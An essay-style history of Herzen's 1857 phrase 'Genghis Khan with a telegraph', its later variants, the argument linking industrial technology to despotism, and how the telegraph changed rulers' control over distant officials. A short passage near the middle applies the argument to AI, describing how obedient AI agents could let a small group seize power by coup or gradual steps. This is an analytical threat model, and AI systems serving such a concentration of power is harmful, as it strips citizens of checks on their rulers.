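# "Genghis Khan with a Telegraph": Industrial Technology, Despotism and Advanced AI

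## What Herzen wrote in 1857 and how the phrase spread

"Genghis Khan with a telegraph" is a Russian expression for a despotic government with modern technology. Despotism, or autocracy, means rule by one person or a small group whom no court, parliament or election can stop. The expression goes back to Alexander Herzen, a Russian writer in exile in London, who used the image in an open letter to Tsar Alexander II in October 1857. Herzen argued that if progress took place only in the government, Russia would show the world a tyranny equipped with everything that free people had invented. Later writers applied the phrase to tsars, Bolsheviks, Nazis and an American president, and some replaced the telegraph with a hydrogen bomb. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes Herzen's warning relevant again because it could take over work, such as watching a population or carrying out orders, for which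 earlier despots needed other people's cooperation.

### The exile and his newspaper

Herzen (1812–1870) grew up in Moscow as the illegitimate but well-treated son of a rich nobleman. According to his translator, Kathleen Parthe (2012), in *Putin Should Consider a 19th-Century Blogger*, he used his wealth after the European revolutions of 1848 to address Russia from abroad. He issued proclamations and almanacs from a print shop in London, out of the censor's reach. In the summer of 1857 he began publishing the newspaper *Kolokol* (The Bell), which sympathisers smuggled into the Russian empire.

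The Russian philosopher Vladimir Kantor, in *The Tragedy of Herzen, or Seduction by Radicalism* (2012), puts the paper's print run at 2,500 to 3,000 copies at its height, which was extraordinary for the time. Its most important readers were high officials and the emperor. Early in 1858 Herzen sent Alexander an issue in a sealed parcel, and Kantor infers that one of Herzen's agents had direct access to the palace. The Danish critic Georg Brandes, in *Impressions of Russia* (1889), described how Herzen printed secret state papers and exposed embezzlement and fraud, and judged that he soon became the most influential man in the country. An open letter to the tsar in *Kolokol* therefore had a fair chance of reaching him.

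When Herzen wrote the warning in 1857, he hoped for reform from above but also distrusted it, and he was not yet an enemy of Alexander II. Alexander had succeeded his father, Nicholas I, in 1855, during the Crimean War, which Russia lost to Britain, France and the Ottoman Empire. He was preparing reforms, above all the emancipation of the serfs, the peasants whom the law bound to their landlords. In February 1858, Herzen announced in *Kolokol* that he would support Alexander for as long as he pursued emancipation.

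### Korf's book and Herzen's answer

Herzen was replying to a book that Baron Modest Korf, a librarian, published in St Petersburg in early 1857 about how Nicholas I came to the throne in December 1825. That month a group of officers, many of whom wanted a constitution and an end to serfdom, led troops onto a square in the capital and refused to swear allegiance to the new tsar. Nicholas broke them up with cannon fire, hanged five of the leaders and sent many others to Siberia. Russians call the rebels the Decembrists. Korf wrote the book at the court's request, and Alexander II ordered the edition for the general public. According to Konstantin Dushenko's history of the phrase, *From ‘Genghis Khan with rockets’ to a ‘gas station with nukes’* (2023), its purpose was to belittle the Decembrists and discredit their motives.

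Herzen, who had been thirteen at the time of the revolt, wanted to show that history justified it. Dushenko reads the letter as a challenge to the idea that the government is the only European in Russia. The poet Alexander Pushkin had expressed this idea in a line that was unknown to the public in 1857. Since Peter the Great, the state had imported ships, academies and ministries without popular demand for them. Anyone who took Pushkin's line literally could conclude that rebels against the state were also opposing progress.

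Herzen answered that if Russia had made all its progress in the government alone, the world would have seen an unprecedented autocracy, "armed with all that freedom has developed". It would have been "slavery and violence, supported by all that science has found". He likened it to Genghis Khan with telegraphs, steamships and railways, with Carnot and Monge on his staff and his Minié rifles and Congreve rockets under Batu's command.

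A Russian reader of 1857 would have known these names. Lazare Carnot was the engineer who organised the mass armies of the French Revolution, and Gaspard Monge was the mathematician who helped to organise its production of guns and powder. Both used their science to serve a republic, whereas Herzen imagines the same sort of talent serving a khan. The Minié rifle, a French design of the late 1840s, fired a bullet with a hollow base that expanded on firing and gripped the grooves of the barrel. A soldier could load it about as fast as an old smooth-bored musket and hit a man at several times the distance. Congreve rockets, named after the British officer William Congreve, were gunpowder projectiles with a range of up to three kilometres. The British fired them at Boulogne in 1806 and at Copenhagen in 1807, where much of the city burned, but armies were already giving them up when Herzen wrote.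 Batu, Genghis Khan's grandson, conquered the Russian principalities between 1237 and 1240. His is the most pointed name on the list, because Herzen uses it to compare Russia's own government to the commander of the army that once subjugated the country, now armed with new rifles.

Herzen's warning applied only to a country in which the rulers took over the results of free inquiry while everybody else stood still. He did not consider the telegraph or the railway harmful in itself, and he counted both among the achievements of freedom. The Decembrists mattered to him as evidence that Russia did not quite fit this description. Some Russians had moved forward against the government's will, and Korf was now trying to dismiss them.

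It is less clear how far Herzen thought the description did fit. Parthe quotes him as calling the tsar's continued use of the Third Section, the political police, a case of "Genghis Khan plus the telegraph", which would mean he was describing the tsar's actual rule and not a hypothetical one. The sentence about Korf's book does not mention the police. Either Herzen returned to the image later, with the police in mind, or Parthe has combined two of his complaints. The two are closely related in any case. Parthe notes that soon after the reforms began, Herzen saw the problem with reform from above that was not secured by laws or institutions. In 1861 the government freed the serfs, but it also arrested many students and closed universities.

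Some liberals thought Herzen was wrong about where the danger lay. Boris Chicherin, a historian and follower of Hegel, expected the state itself to overcome tyranny through slow legal reform. In a letter that *Kolokol* printed in 1858, he accused Herzen of caring little for citizenship and enlightenment, which need patient work, and of inviting the peasants to take up the axe. Kantor sides with Chicherin and points out that Herzen had been threatening the government with a peasant rising since his first leaflet of 1853. Chicherin thought a government that was ahead of society would help society catch up, while Herzen thought that without outside pressure it might simply keep its advantage.

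### What Russia had in 1857

Russia had little of the equipment on Herzen's list. Brandes blamed Nicholas I, who had prohibited railway building. When Nicholas died in 1855, according to Brandes, the empire had only one line, between St Petersburg and Moscow. Officials ran it so badly that merchants found it safer and cheaper to send their goods by wagon. Brandes exaggerated slightly, since a short line also joined the capital to the palace town of Tsarskoye Selo and another ran from Warsaw towards Vienna. Even so, the whole empire, which reached to the Pacific, had only roughly a thousand kilometres of track.

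The telegraph had spread further. The government began building long electric lines in the early 1850s and sped up the work during the Crimean War. By 1857 wires connected St Petersburg with Moscow, Warsaw and the Black Sea coast, but none crossed Siberia. In the same war, Russia's enemies used several of the other technologies on Herzen's list. Steamships supplied the British and French troops who besieged Sevastopol, and many of those troops carried Minié rifles. Much of the list was therefore technology that had just been used to defeat Russia. Herzen was forecasting what would follow if a defeated autocracy bought the same things and changed nothing else. He could only forecast this, because Nicholas, the despot his readers remembered, had been more inclined to keep railways out than to use them to rule.

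### Who said it first

About a century later Bertram Wolfe, an American historian of communism, disputed Herzen's authorship. Wolfe had used the line in public lectures, in the form of a prediction that Genghis Khan would some day return with the telegraph. When he wanted to print it, he searched Herzen's works and asked colleagues but could not find the source. He then wrote to the journal *Slavic Review* to correct the attribution, saying that the phrase came from Ernest Coeurderoy, a French revolutionary who had known Herzen in London. According to Wolfe, it appeared in Coeurderoy's *Hurrah!!! ou la Révolution par les Cosaques* ("Hurrah, or the Revolution by the Cossacks"), published in London in 1854.

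The evidence that the phrase came from Coeurderoy is thin. Wolfe got the attribution secondhand from a professor at Marburg, and he gave no page number and quoted none of the French. By his own account, he only presumed that Coeurderoy had said it to Herzen in person. But the whole image appears under Herzen's name in the 1857 letter, which Wolfe evidently did not come across.

Coeurderoy's book is also hard to check. The historian Max Nettlau, whose notice of Coeurderoy opens Libertarian Labyrinth's *In Which the Phantoms Reappear*, knew of perhaps fifty surviving copies of Coeurderoy's six books and booklets combined, most of them held by three or four collectors. Governments banned these writings, and Coeurderoy's fellow exiles, whom he had insulted, in effect banned them too. In the early 1880s, his mother burned the many copies she had gathered.

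Even if the words do appear in the 1854 book, they would have meant something else there. By Wolfe's summary, Coeurderoy looked forward to a Russian invasion. He had decided that Western socialists could not bring down the old order by themselves, and he hoped that barbarians with modern technology would do it for them and clear the way for a society without state, religion or private property. Herzen's khan, by contrast, rules from the capital of the country he oppresses. The letter leaves open the possibility that Herzen picked up the image in conversation with Coeurderoy. But he could not have taken from him the condition that progress happen only in the government, because that condition is irrelevant to an argument for invasion.

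Misquotation and misattribution have added to the confusion. English speakers often quote Herzen's phrase as "Genghis Khan with a railroad and telegraph", or quote him as beginning with "what I'm really afraid of", but both are later paraphrases. His sentence has "telegraphs" in the plural, puts steamships before railways, and doesn't use "I". The Soviet historian Mikhail Pokrovsky credited the phrase to Leo Tolstoy, and one émigré claimed that Leon Trotsky, who died in 1940, before the atomic bomb existed, had called Stalin a Genghis Khan with an atomic bomb.

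### What later users changed

Dushenko's study, first published in the journal *Russia in Global Affairs*, is the main source for the phrase's later history. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, produced the English version, and its editors built it around a complaint about Josep Borrell, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. The dated quotations are valuable, but the talk of anti-Russian slurs looks more like RT's contribution.

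Few people repeated Herzen's image until the 1890s, when Tolstoy applied it to every modern government. Revolutionaries mostly used it to describe tsarist Russia, as Herzen had, and so did the early Soviet press, after that regime had fallen. Émigrés applied it to the Bolsheviks. This changed the image, because Herzen had pictured an old dynasty with new tools, while the Bolsheviks were new rulers who had risen through a revolution. Nikolay Ustryalov, an émigré who favoured reconciliation with the Soviet state, objected that this new element was not "something absolutely primitive and homogeneous".

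During the Second World War, Herzen's Genghis Khan came to stand for a foreign invader. In 1941 a Soviet writer credited Herzen with foreseeing "the coming barbarians equipped with advanced technology", meaning the German army, which had just invaded. The writer left out Herzen's condition about the government. After the war, the émigré philosopher Semyon Frank restored part of Herzen's thought. His new Genghis Khan also attacked Europe, with bombers, gas chambers and the threat of atomic bombs, but came from Europe itself.

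After nuclear weapons appeared, some writers gave Genghis Khan a bomb instead of a telegraph, and the phrase came to describe a danger mainly to his neighbours. When Georgy Malenkov headed the Soviet government after Stalin's death, the émigré journalist Pavel Berlin published an article called "Genghis Khan with a hydrogen bomb". He traced Russian communism back to the Mongols and, much like Herzen, complained that both had mastered the latest technology without the culture that produced it. But Berlin called the telegraph "peaceful and innocent", whereas Herzen had listed telegraphs, steamships and railways before any weapon, and so had counted peaceful inventions as part of the danger. In the same year J. Anthony Marcus, a Russian-born anti-communist, told American readers that Malenkov was a Genghis Khan with atomic and hydrogen bombs, bent on dominating the world.

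From the late 1960s Soviet writers used the phrase against their own opponents, one against Mao's China and others against the West. A 1971 article on the arms race in space quoted Herzen's list without Carnot and Monge, described him as fearing for science in the hands of colonial robbers, and added that modern Genghis Khans owned television, lasers and computers. In an American version, attributed to the Supreme Court justice William Douglas and dated to 1955, an industrialised Asia produces a Genghis Khan with a hydrogen bomb. Here the name had more to do with race than with despotism, and Dushenko connects it with the old Western talk of a "yellow peril".

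The French version of the phrase left out Genghis Khan. In 1973 the art historian Pierre Daix published a conversation in which the Soviet Union was called "the Congo with thermonuclear rockets". He credited the words to Pierre Courtade, a French communist who had died ten years before. The attribution is doubtful because Courtade, as far as anyone knows, stayed loyal to Moscow. The Swiss journalist François Bondy picked up the phrase and explicitly linked it to Herzen. Bondy was "not at all convinced" by a hope of the détente years, that a more complicated economy would weaken the Soviet regime because highly qualified Russians would not put up with totalitarianism. His use of the phrase is the closest of the Cold War uses to the letter of 1857, since he too doubted that advanced technology would make a government freer.

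"Upper Volta with missiles", a joke among diplomats in Moscow that was in print by October 1983, kept the form but dropped that doubt. Borrell's 2023 remark that Russia was like a gas station whose owner has an atomic bomb did the same. Dushenko counts both as descendants of Herzen's sentence, but only Bondy is on record as making the connection, and the rest of the descent is inferred from resemblance. Both jokes are about the weakness of a poor country with a single frightening weapon, whereas Herzen had imagined a government that had every advantage science could supply and ruled over subjects who had none.

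## The argument and its parts

Herzen's one-sentence argument leaves most of its steps unstated. It starts from the fact that earlier despots had little to fear from the law, but needed a lot of money and time to rule. A khan or a tsar had to learn what was happening in a distant province, send an order there, move soldiers to enforce it and persuade people that he had a right to rule. He also had to decide questions he knew little about and make sure that his subordinates carried out his decisions. He gave up some of his power to the nobles, priests and governors who did this work, because they expected privileges in return. He left alone whatever he lacked the means to control.

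With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Where no law restrains a ruler, the cost of ruling still does.
2. Industrial technology lowers that cost.
3. It does not lower the cost of resisting by as much.
4. Nothing else, such as a parliament, a church or a rival power, restrains the ruler in place of the old costs.
5. The ruler's domination therefore becomes more complete.

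Herzen's condition that only the government progresses establishes both steps 3 and 4, since subjects who have not progressed have neither the new tools nor the institutions to restrain a ruler. Without that condition, both steps need evidence. Domination is "more complete" here if it reaches more people, or more of each person's life, and leaves fewer ways to escape, even if it is no more cruel.

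### What held earlier rulers back

Alexis de Tocqueville set out the first step in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). No past sovereign, he wrote, ever tried to run a great empire without intermediate powers, or to impose one set of rules on every subject. A sovereign who tried would soon have run into a lack of information, poor administration and, above all, the inequality of his subjects. The Roman emperors could take any man's property or life, but the provinces mostly had separate administrations and the cities had active governments of their own, so the emperors had little control over the details of daily life. Their tyranny weighed terribly on a few people but "did not reach the greater number".

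Inequality held rulers back in aristocratic societies because many of the men who did the government's work held their positions by birth. A king could not appoint or dismiss them at will, or make them all follow the same rules. Once the nobles were gone, a single central power faced a mass of separate and roughly equal individuals. Tocqueville expected that power to act like a guardian who keeps people in permanent childhood, arranging their work, their pleasures and their inheritances. It "would degrade men without tormenting them". He was too hopeful in thinking that equality would soften manners, including the ruler's, and that violent periods would be rare and brief. Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union combined the reach he had foreseen with cruelty on an enormous scale.

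Tocqueville's despotism needs hardly any machinery. Ruling becomes easier mainly because of a social change, the disappearance of the people who used to stand between the ruler and everyone else. The Spanish politician Juan Donoso Cortés later made a similar point in a speech. *The Limits of Statecraft in Juan Donoso Cortés* (Rodríguez Ballvé, 2020) translates part of it, in which an imaginary minister tells parliament that if it holds him responsible for everything, he must appoint every public employee and abolish the old corporations that once stood in the way of despots. A historian who finds that a government grew stronger after it built telegraph lines therefore has to ask whether it had also just abolished its rivals.

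### What the new inventions added

Nine years after Tocqueville's second volume, technology became central to the argument. Donoso Cortés, in *Discurso sobre la dictadura* ("Speech on Dictatorship"), told the Spanish parliament on 4 January 1849 that the world was heading for the most gigantic despotism in human memory. He had once been a liberal, and M. Blake Wilson, who translated his *Letter of October 24, 1851* (2020), attributes his decisive turn to the right to the revolutions of 1848. Wilson adds that the speech made him famous throughout Europe. Its immediate purpose was to defend a government that had suspended constitutional guarantees. Donoso Cortés saw no contradiction between fearing despotism and recommending dictatorship, because he believed that liberty in Europe was already dead.

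He explained the coming despotism with the image of two thermometers, one for religion and one for political repression. People restrained from within by faith need little government, but repression rises as faith declines. In his account, kings became absolute after the Reformation and then acquired standing armies, which gave them "a million arms". These were not enough, so they created police forces to serve as a million eyes. A centralised administration, which received every complaint and petition, gave them a million ears. Finally, governments wanted to be everywhere at once, which led to the telegraph.

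Donoso Cortés then compared his own time with antiquity. He argued that ancient tyrannies were ferocious but physically limited, because states were small and relations between them were impossible. Only Rome had managed tyranny on a large scale. By his own day, steamships and railways had done away with frontiers, and the electric telegraph with distance, so a universal tyrant would meet no physical resistance. He would meet no moral resistance either, because opinion was divided and patriotism was dead.

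Eight years later, Herzen listed the same three inventions: the telegraph, the steamship and the railway. He had published a reply to another of Donoso Cortés's speeches in 1850, but nobody has shown that he took the list from Donoso Cortés. Spain, like Russia, had little of this equipment. Its only mainland railway, a short line from Barcelona to Mataró, had opened about ten weeks before the speech.

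Donoso Cortés also argued that governments first wanted to be everywhere, and that the telegraph followed. Rodríguez Ballvé concludes that Donoso Cortés believed ideas drove technology more than the reverse. This is doubtful as a history of the telegraph, because private inventors and railway companies did much of the work, but it is a useful warning about evidence. If the rulers who buy telegraphs already want more control, then a link between telegraphs and repression does not show that telegraphs made rulers repressive.

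Tolstoy, in *The Kingdom of God Is Within You*, which he finished in 1893, gave the most detailed account of how the new tools fit in with older ones. Modern governments, he argued, no longer claim to be right. They rely on organisation, and they use four methods:

- **Intimidation.** The government presents the existing order as sacred and punishes savagely anyone who tries to change it.
- **Corruption.** It taxes working people and pays the money to officials, who then have their own reasons to defend it.
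- **"Hypnotizing" the people.** Schools, churches, festivals and monuments teach obedience and patriotism from childhood, and despotic governments also ban books that might undo the lesson.
- **Armed force.** The government takes young men away from home and drills them until they will use violence on command.

The methods support one another. Fear, pay and schooling produce men willing to be soldiers, and the soldiers make it possible to collect the taxes, pay the officials and run the schools. Tolstoy called this a circle that nobody could break by force. He discussed technology as part of intimidation, listing railways, telegraphs, telephones, photographs and solitary confinement, which lets a government make people disappear for years without killing them. He wrote that such means make the police and jailers so effective that there is "no chance of overturning the government". The other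 three methods depend mainly on money, teaching and drill. So on Tolstoy's account, the inventions strengthened an existing system, and a government that had telegraphs but could not pay its officials would soon be in trouble.

### Two kinds of state power

All these writers use a ruler's "power" to mean two different things, which the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished in *The autonomous power of the state*. Despotic power is the range of things that rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. Mann illustrated the difference with the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and get her way at once if the victim is close at hand, but has trouble getting at people who are out of her sight.

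The distinction explains how a strong state can be free and a despot weak. The Chinese emperor in theory owned the whole country and could do as he liked with anybody in it, but his government could not have deducted a tax from every subject's wages. No state could assess and tax income at source before about 1850, according to Mann. A modern democracy does this every month, stores information on everyone and can enforce a decision almost anywhere within the day. Yet its leaders cannot openly seize their opponents' property or kill them. Combining the two kinds of power gives four types of state:

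| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: Assyria, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, roughly |

In these terms, Genghis Khan is an imperial ruler, and Herzen warns of an imperial state that becomes authoritarian by acquiring telegraphs and railways. The same equipment can turn a feudal kingdom into a democracy with an efficient civil service. Mann found that infrastructural power has grown through most of history, and that industry greatly increased it, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no long-run trend. If he is right, better communications do not generally lead to despotism. Step 4 of the argument, the absence of other restraints, has to come from a country's politics.

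Mann added two qualifications. A state with more infrastructural power makes more binding rules, so it is more likely to act despotically towards individuals and weak minorities, even if it is a democracy. But despotism may also weaken infrastructural power. Mann thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union gave up some infrastructural reach in exchange for their despotic power, and that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. He said this in passing and gave no figures. If it holds more generally, a despot with the same equipment as a free country gets less out of it, because people cooperate more willingly with a government in which they have some say.

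### How much the argument proves

Writers who invoke Herzen's phrase draw conclusions of very different strength from it. Naming these conclusions is helpful because evidence for a weak one is often treated as evidence for a strong one.

The capacity claim is that technology lets rulers do more than they could before. To test it, a historian needs to measure the same tasks before and after the technology arrived: how long an order took to arrive, how many soldiers the government could move in a week, what share of incomes it taxed, and how many people it had on file. The modern state's ability to tax wages at source is good evidence for the claim. But this evidence concerns only the government, and would be just as true if the government's opponents had gained twice as much.

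The balance claim is that the ruled lose power relative to the ruler. To test it, a historian has to measure both sides. One could compare districts that got a railway early with similar districts that got it late, and ask how quickly troops arrived and how far revolts spread. The comparison is hard to make fairly because governments build lines where they expect trouble. Counting revolts is not enough either, because a quiet province may be terrified or contented, or it may have won concessions because the government feared it. Herzen made the balance claim, but only for a country where the government had all the progress to itself.

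The permanence claim is that nobody can overthrow the regime. Long survival does not prove this, because governments can look stable until shortly before they fall. Defenders of the claim would have to rule out every known way a regime can fall, including popular revolt, a palace coup, an army mutiny, defeat by a foreign power and a succession dispute. If the claim is meant as a general rule about well-equipped governments, the fall of any one of them disproves it.

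King Louis-Philippe of France had a large standing army, a police force, the most centralised administration in Europe and a state telegraph of signal towers, yet he lost his throne in three days in February 1848, less than a year before Donoso Cortés spoke. Donoso Cortés took this to mean that there was still too little despotism in the world. A simpler reading is that these tools did not save the king. Donoso Cortés came close to this view himself in a letter of October 1851 from Paris, where he was now ambassador. He advised that no dictatorship in France could last unless it relied on the people, and that any power which sought its support only among the rich was lost. This advice is hard to reconcile with the tyrant in his speech, who meets no resistance.

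Tolstoy also took back part of the permanence claim. He conceded that rebels might overthrow a government in circumstances especially unfavourable to it, as in France in 1870. Their new government would have to defend itself against the people it had displaced, and would usually be at least as oppressive as the old one. The claim that oppression survives changes of regime is a different thesis, and it depends little on telegraphs. The tsar's government, which had all the equipment on Tolstoy's list, fell in 1917.

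Both men had reasons to overstate their case. Donoso Cortés wanted a religious revival, which he thought improbable, and said new constitutions and guarantees could not help. Tolstoy wanted his readers to give up violence and refuse to serve the state. If an ordinary revolution could succeed, neither remedy would seem as urgent. Tocqueville, who wanted practical reforms, thought the dangers were formidable but not insurmountable. He expected the love of independence in democratic societies to supply "fresh weapons to each succeeding generation".

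### The symmetry objection

The most common reply to Herzen's argument is that a technology that helps the ruler also helps the ruled to organise, so its net effect is uncertain. People who raise this symmetry objection accept the capacity claim but dispute step 3.

Nineteenth-century liberals were confident that industrial technology would promote liberty. Michel Chevalier was a French economist from the school of Henri de Saint-Simon, whose followers expected industry to remake society. According to Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Michel Chevalier*, the French government commissioned him to visit the United States in 1833 and report on its transport. He came back convinced that better transport was democratic in itself. Last Best Hope of Earth's *Infrastructure’s Fostering of Democracy* (2016) summarises his reasoning. Travellers had once needed a train of luggage, provisions, servants and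 guards, so only people with means could travel, and improving communications therefore promoted "a real, positive, and practical liberty". Chevalier was right that the poor gained more from cheap travel than the rich, who could already travel. But the freedom to travel is not the same as the power to resist a government, and he formed his view in a country without a despot, where it could not be tested.

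Tocqueville was more cautious. He thought printing had sped up the spread of equality, and with it the isolation that makes people easy to rule, but was also one of the best remedies. A lone citizen whom the government mistreats can use a newspaper to appeal to the whole nation. Citizens who form an association can become as hard to oppress as a great nobleman once was. But he relied on a free press, independent courts and elected local bodies, and a despot can close all of them.

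Some of Tolstoy's own points support the objection. One chapter before he declared governments unbreakable, he argued that people no longer needed the state in order to cooperate, because the growth of communications had made them "completely able to dispense with state aid" in forming societies, companies and congresses. He also gave education and better communication among the people as reasons why governments needed ever larger armies. By his account, the same inventions made ruling easier in some ways and harder in others, and he never worked out which effect was larger.

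Mann made the most general form of the objection, arguing that hardly any technique of power belongs by nature to the state or to its subjects. Writing began in the temple storehouses of Mesopotamia, where scribes recorded property and debts, and it later helped to run the first empires. Simpler alphabets and parchment then made it available to traders, village priests and small trading peoples such as the Phoenicians and Greeks, whose power came to rival that of the empires. Techniques have also passed from private groups to states. The Soviet state's systems of communication, surveillance and accounting resembled those that capitalist firms had pioneered. A later article, *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, applies the point to infrastructural power as a whole, arguing that it can serve despotic ends, especially in wartime, but also gives firms and civic groups channels for contesting the state's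 actions.

The history of writing supports the objection less than it first appears to. About two thousand years passed between the first Mesopotamian tablets and the spread of the alphabet, too long to help people who lived under the empires in between. Equal access would also not mean equal benefit. A government that owns the telegraph offices can read its opponents' messages and refuse to send them. It is also already organised, while its opponents must first find one another and expose themselves to the police by looking for allies. But a ruler has to keep control everywhere and all the time, while a revolt may need to succeed only once, in the capital. The symmetry objection therefore shows that the balance claim does not follow from the capacity claim, but leaves open which way the balance tips. It may well tip differently for sending orders than for moving troops or watching people.

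### The argument applied to AI

AI extends Herzen's argument because it could reduce a ruler's dependence on human obedience, which the telegraph and the railway left largely in place. An officer who received a telegram could still refuse to act on it. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software or machines. If such agents could do the work of clerks, censors, police and soldiers, a ruler would need the cooperation of far fewer people. He would still need the agents to do what he wanted. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what it is meant to pursue, but it doesn't determine whose intentions the system serves, so success in alignment could give a despot officials more dependable than any human ones. The danger doesn't require an existing despot. In AI-enabled power concentration, a small group gains control over a society through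 AI, by a coup or by gradual steps, and the group could start out inside an elected government or a company. Step 3 then depends on whether everyone else has agents of comparable ability, and step 4 on whether courts, legislatures or rival powers can still stop the group when it no longer needs human staff.

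## How the telegraph changed control over distant officials

Before the telegraph, an order usually travelled no faster than the rider or ship that carried it. An official in a distant province had to deal with a riot or a border incident before he could learn what the ruler wanted, so he had discretion whatever the law said about his powers. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting a subordinate (the agent) to do what a superior (the principal) wants when the superior cannot see everything the subordinate does.

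### Delay and discretion

An official who asks for instructions has to wait for a time *T*:

*T* = 2*d*/*v* + *t*

Here *d* is the distance to the capital, *v* is the speed of a message and *t* is the time the ruler takes to decide. The distance counts twice because the question has to reach the capital and the answer has to come back. The official can refer a matter to the capital only if it can wait for the answer, and he has to decide anything more urgent himself.

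In the eighteenth century, Tobolsk, the old capital of Siberia, was two months from Moscow even under ideal conditions, according to John Randolph's *Communication and Obligation* (2017), a history of the Russian post. If ministers took two weeks to decide, a governor there waited four and a half months for a reply. Faster decisions would have shortened the wait by two weeks at most. With a telegraph line, messages take minutes or hours, and the wait falls to about two weeks, nearly all of it spent on the decision. A ruler who decides on the same day can then give orders about a riot while it is still going on.

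Before the telegraph, rulers coped with long delays by writing detailed instructions in advance, appointing relatives or proven loyalists, and punishing disobedience afterwards. The telegraph also let them intervene while events were still unfolding. It helped less with finding out the truth, because a governor could lie in a telegram as easily as in a letter, but a ruler who doubted a report could now quickly ask somebody else.

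### Riders, towers and wires

The Mongols had already made *v* about as large as horses allowed. Ögödei, Genghis Khan's son and successor, set up a postal relay in about 1229, two years after his father's death. *The Postal Relay System in Western Asia under the Mongol Rule* (Kim, 2022) describes a route of 37 stations, about thirty kilometres apart, between the Mongol capital Karakorum and north China. Messengers changed horses at the stations and, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Yam (route)*, covered 200 to 300 kilometres a day.

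The Russian post took its term for relay duty from the Mongol system, and it was no faster. Under Peter the Great, mail riders were supposed to average eight versts an hour (a verst is slightly more than a kilometre), and later rules demanded up to twelve in good seasons. A rider who kept up these speeds day and night would have covered 200 to 300 kilometres a day, the same as his Mongol predecessor. In practice, Randolph reports, couriers in the Urals in the 1740s managed 50 to 70. The government improved the network mainly by expanding it. By 1854 it had 3,950 stations and more than 50,000 horses, which local communities had to supply.

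The first big gain in speed came from the optical telegraph, on which operators passed coded signals from tower to tower by sight. Nicholas I opened a line between St Petersburg and Warsaw in 1839. Kruzhnov, in *Optical Telegraph*, gives its length as 1,200 kilometres and says a signal passed through all 149 stations in fifteen minutes. A Warsaw newspaper of 1839, reprinted in *Telegraf optyczny w Warszawie* ("The Optical Telegraph in Warsaw"), promised news "within a few hours". Both figures can be right, because a message consists of many signals. The line needed a staff of nearly 2,000, and fog could stop it. The Russian government replaced it with the electric telegraph in 1854.

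The table compares these systems over the distance from St Petersburg to Warsaw. It leaves out the time for deciding.

| Means | One way, 1,200 km | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mongol relay riders, at 200–300 km a day | 4–6 days | 8–12 days |
| Russian couriers, 1825 | 5–7 days | 9–14 days |
| Optical telegraph, from 1839 | a few hours | within a day, in clear weather |
| Electric telegraph, from 1854 | minutes, or hours if the line was busy | within a day, often much less |

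In the six centuries before the towers, Russia's rulers could send messages no faster than the Mongols had. The electric telegraph was only slightly faster than the towers on a clear day, but it needed far fewer people and worked in fog, so governments could extend it to many more places.

### The interregnum of 1825

The couriers in the table carried letters about who was emperor. Alexander I died on 1 December 1825 by the Western calendar, at Taganrog on the Sea of Azov, at least 1,500 kilometres from his capital, St Petersburg. The news reached Warsaw on the evening of 7 December and St Petersburg on 9 December, eight days after his death.

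Alexander's legal heir was his brother Constantine, who governed Poland from Warsaw. But Constantine did not want the throne, and in 1823 Alexander had secretly named a younger brother, Nicholas, as heir instead. When the news arrived in St Petersburg, Nicholas swore allegiance to Constantine and had the government and the guards do the same. Moscow took the oath three days later, and the First Army, at Mogilev, took it the day after that. Constantine had already renounced the crown in front of his court on 7 December, but his letters did not reach St Petersburg until 15 December, after much of the empire had sworn loyalty to him.

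Nicholas sent a courier the same day to ask Constantine to come and abdicate in public. Constantine's refusal arrived on 24 December. That day Nicholas also received a report from Taganrog naming conspirators in the army. Its sender, who did not know who was emperor, had addressed it to Constantine and sent one copy to each city. Two days later, when the regiments had to swear a second oath, now to Nicholas, the Decembrists led about 3,000 soldiers onto Senate Square shouting for Constantine.

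An electric telegraph would have greatly shortened this crisis. Nicholas could have learned of Alexander's death within hours and of Constantine's refusal of the throne the next day, before anyone outside the capital had sworn the wrong oath. The death caught the conspirators unprepared, but the slow post gave them more than two weeks to organise. It also gave them a plausible story to tell the soldiers, who had just sworn loyalty to Constantine.

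Slow letters were only part of the cause. Belousov (2021), in *Unnoticed Coup D’état*, argues that Alexander never meant to publish his manifesto, and that Nicholas swore the oath as part of a plan to pressure his brother and take power with the help of generals and senior officials. Other historians think that Mikhail Miloradovich, the military governor of the capital, forced Nicholas to stand aside. On either account, the secrecy and rivalries would have existed even with a telegraph. Constantine could still have refused by telegraph to abdicate publicly.

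The slow post hurt the rebels as well. Their allies in Ukraine learned of the rising in the capital only after it had been defeated. They brought out about 1,000 men of the Chernigov Regiment two weeks after that rising, and the government beat each group separately. A telegraph open to both sides might have helped the conspirators rise on the same day, but the government would have owned the line.

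### India in 1857 and the Cape in 1879

The Indian rebellion of 1857 was an early test of the electric telegraph in an empire at war. The rebellion began among Indian soldiers at Meerut on 10 May, five months before Herzen's letter. The East India Company, which governed most of India for Britain, had built several thousand miles of telegraph line over the previous few years. On 11 May telegraph clerks in Delhi warned the station at Ambala that mutineers had arrived from Meerut and were burning houses. The warning reached Lahore, where British officers disarmed the Indian regiments on 13 May, before the soldiers could act. British officials afterwards credited the telegraph with saving India, and the rebels evidently thought it important too, since they tore down hundreds of miles of wire.

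The Lahore episode is good evidence that the telegraph strengthened British rule, but weaker evidence that it strengthened central control over officials. Robert Montgomery, the senior civil official in the city, used information received by telegraph to disarm the regiments without waiting for orders. London could not have sent him orders in time, because no telegraph line reached India until 1865 and news of the rebellion took about six weeks to reach London. The telegraph also deserves less credit than it has been given, because the British had reinforcements from overseas and new recruits from the Punjab, while the rebels lacked a common command.

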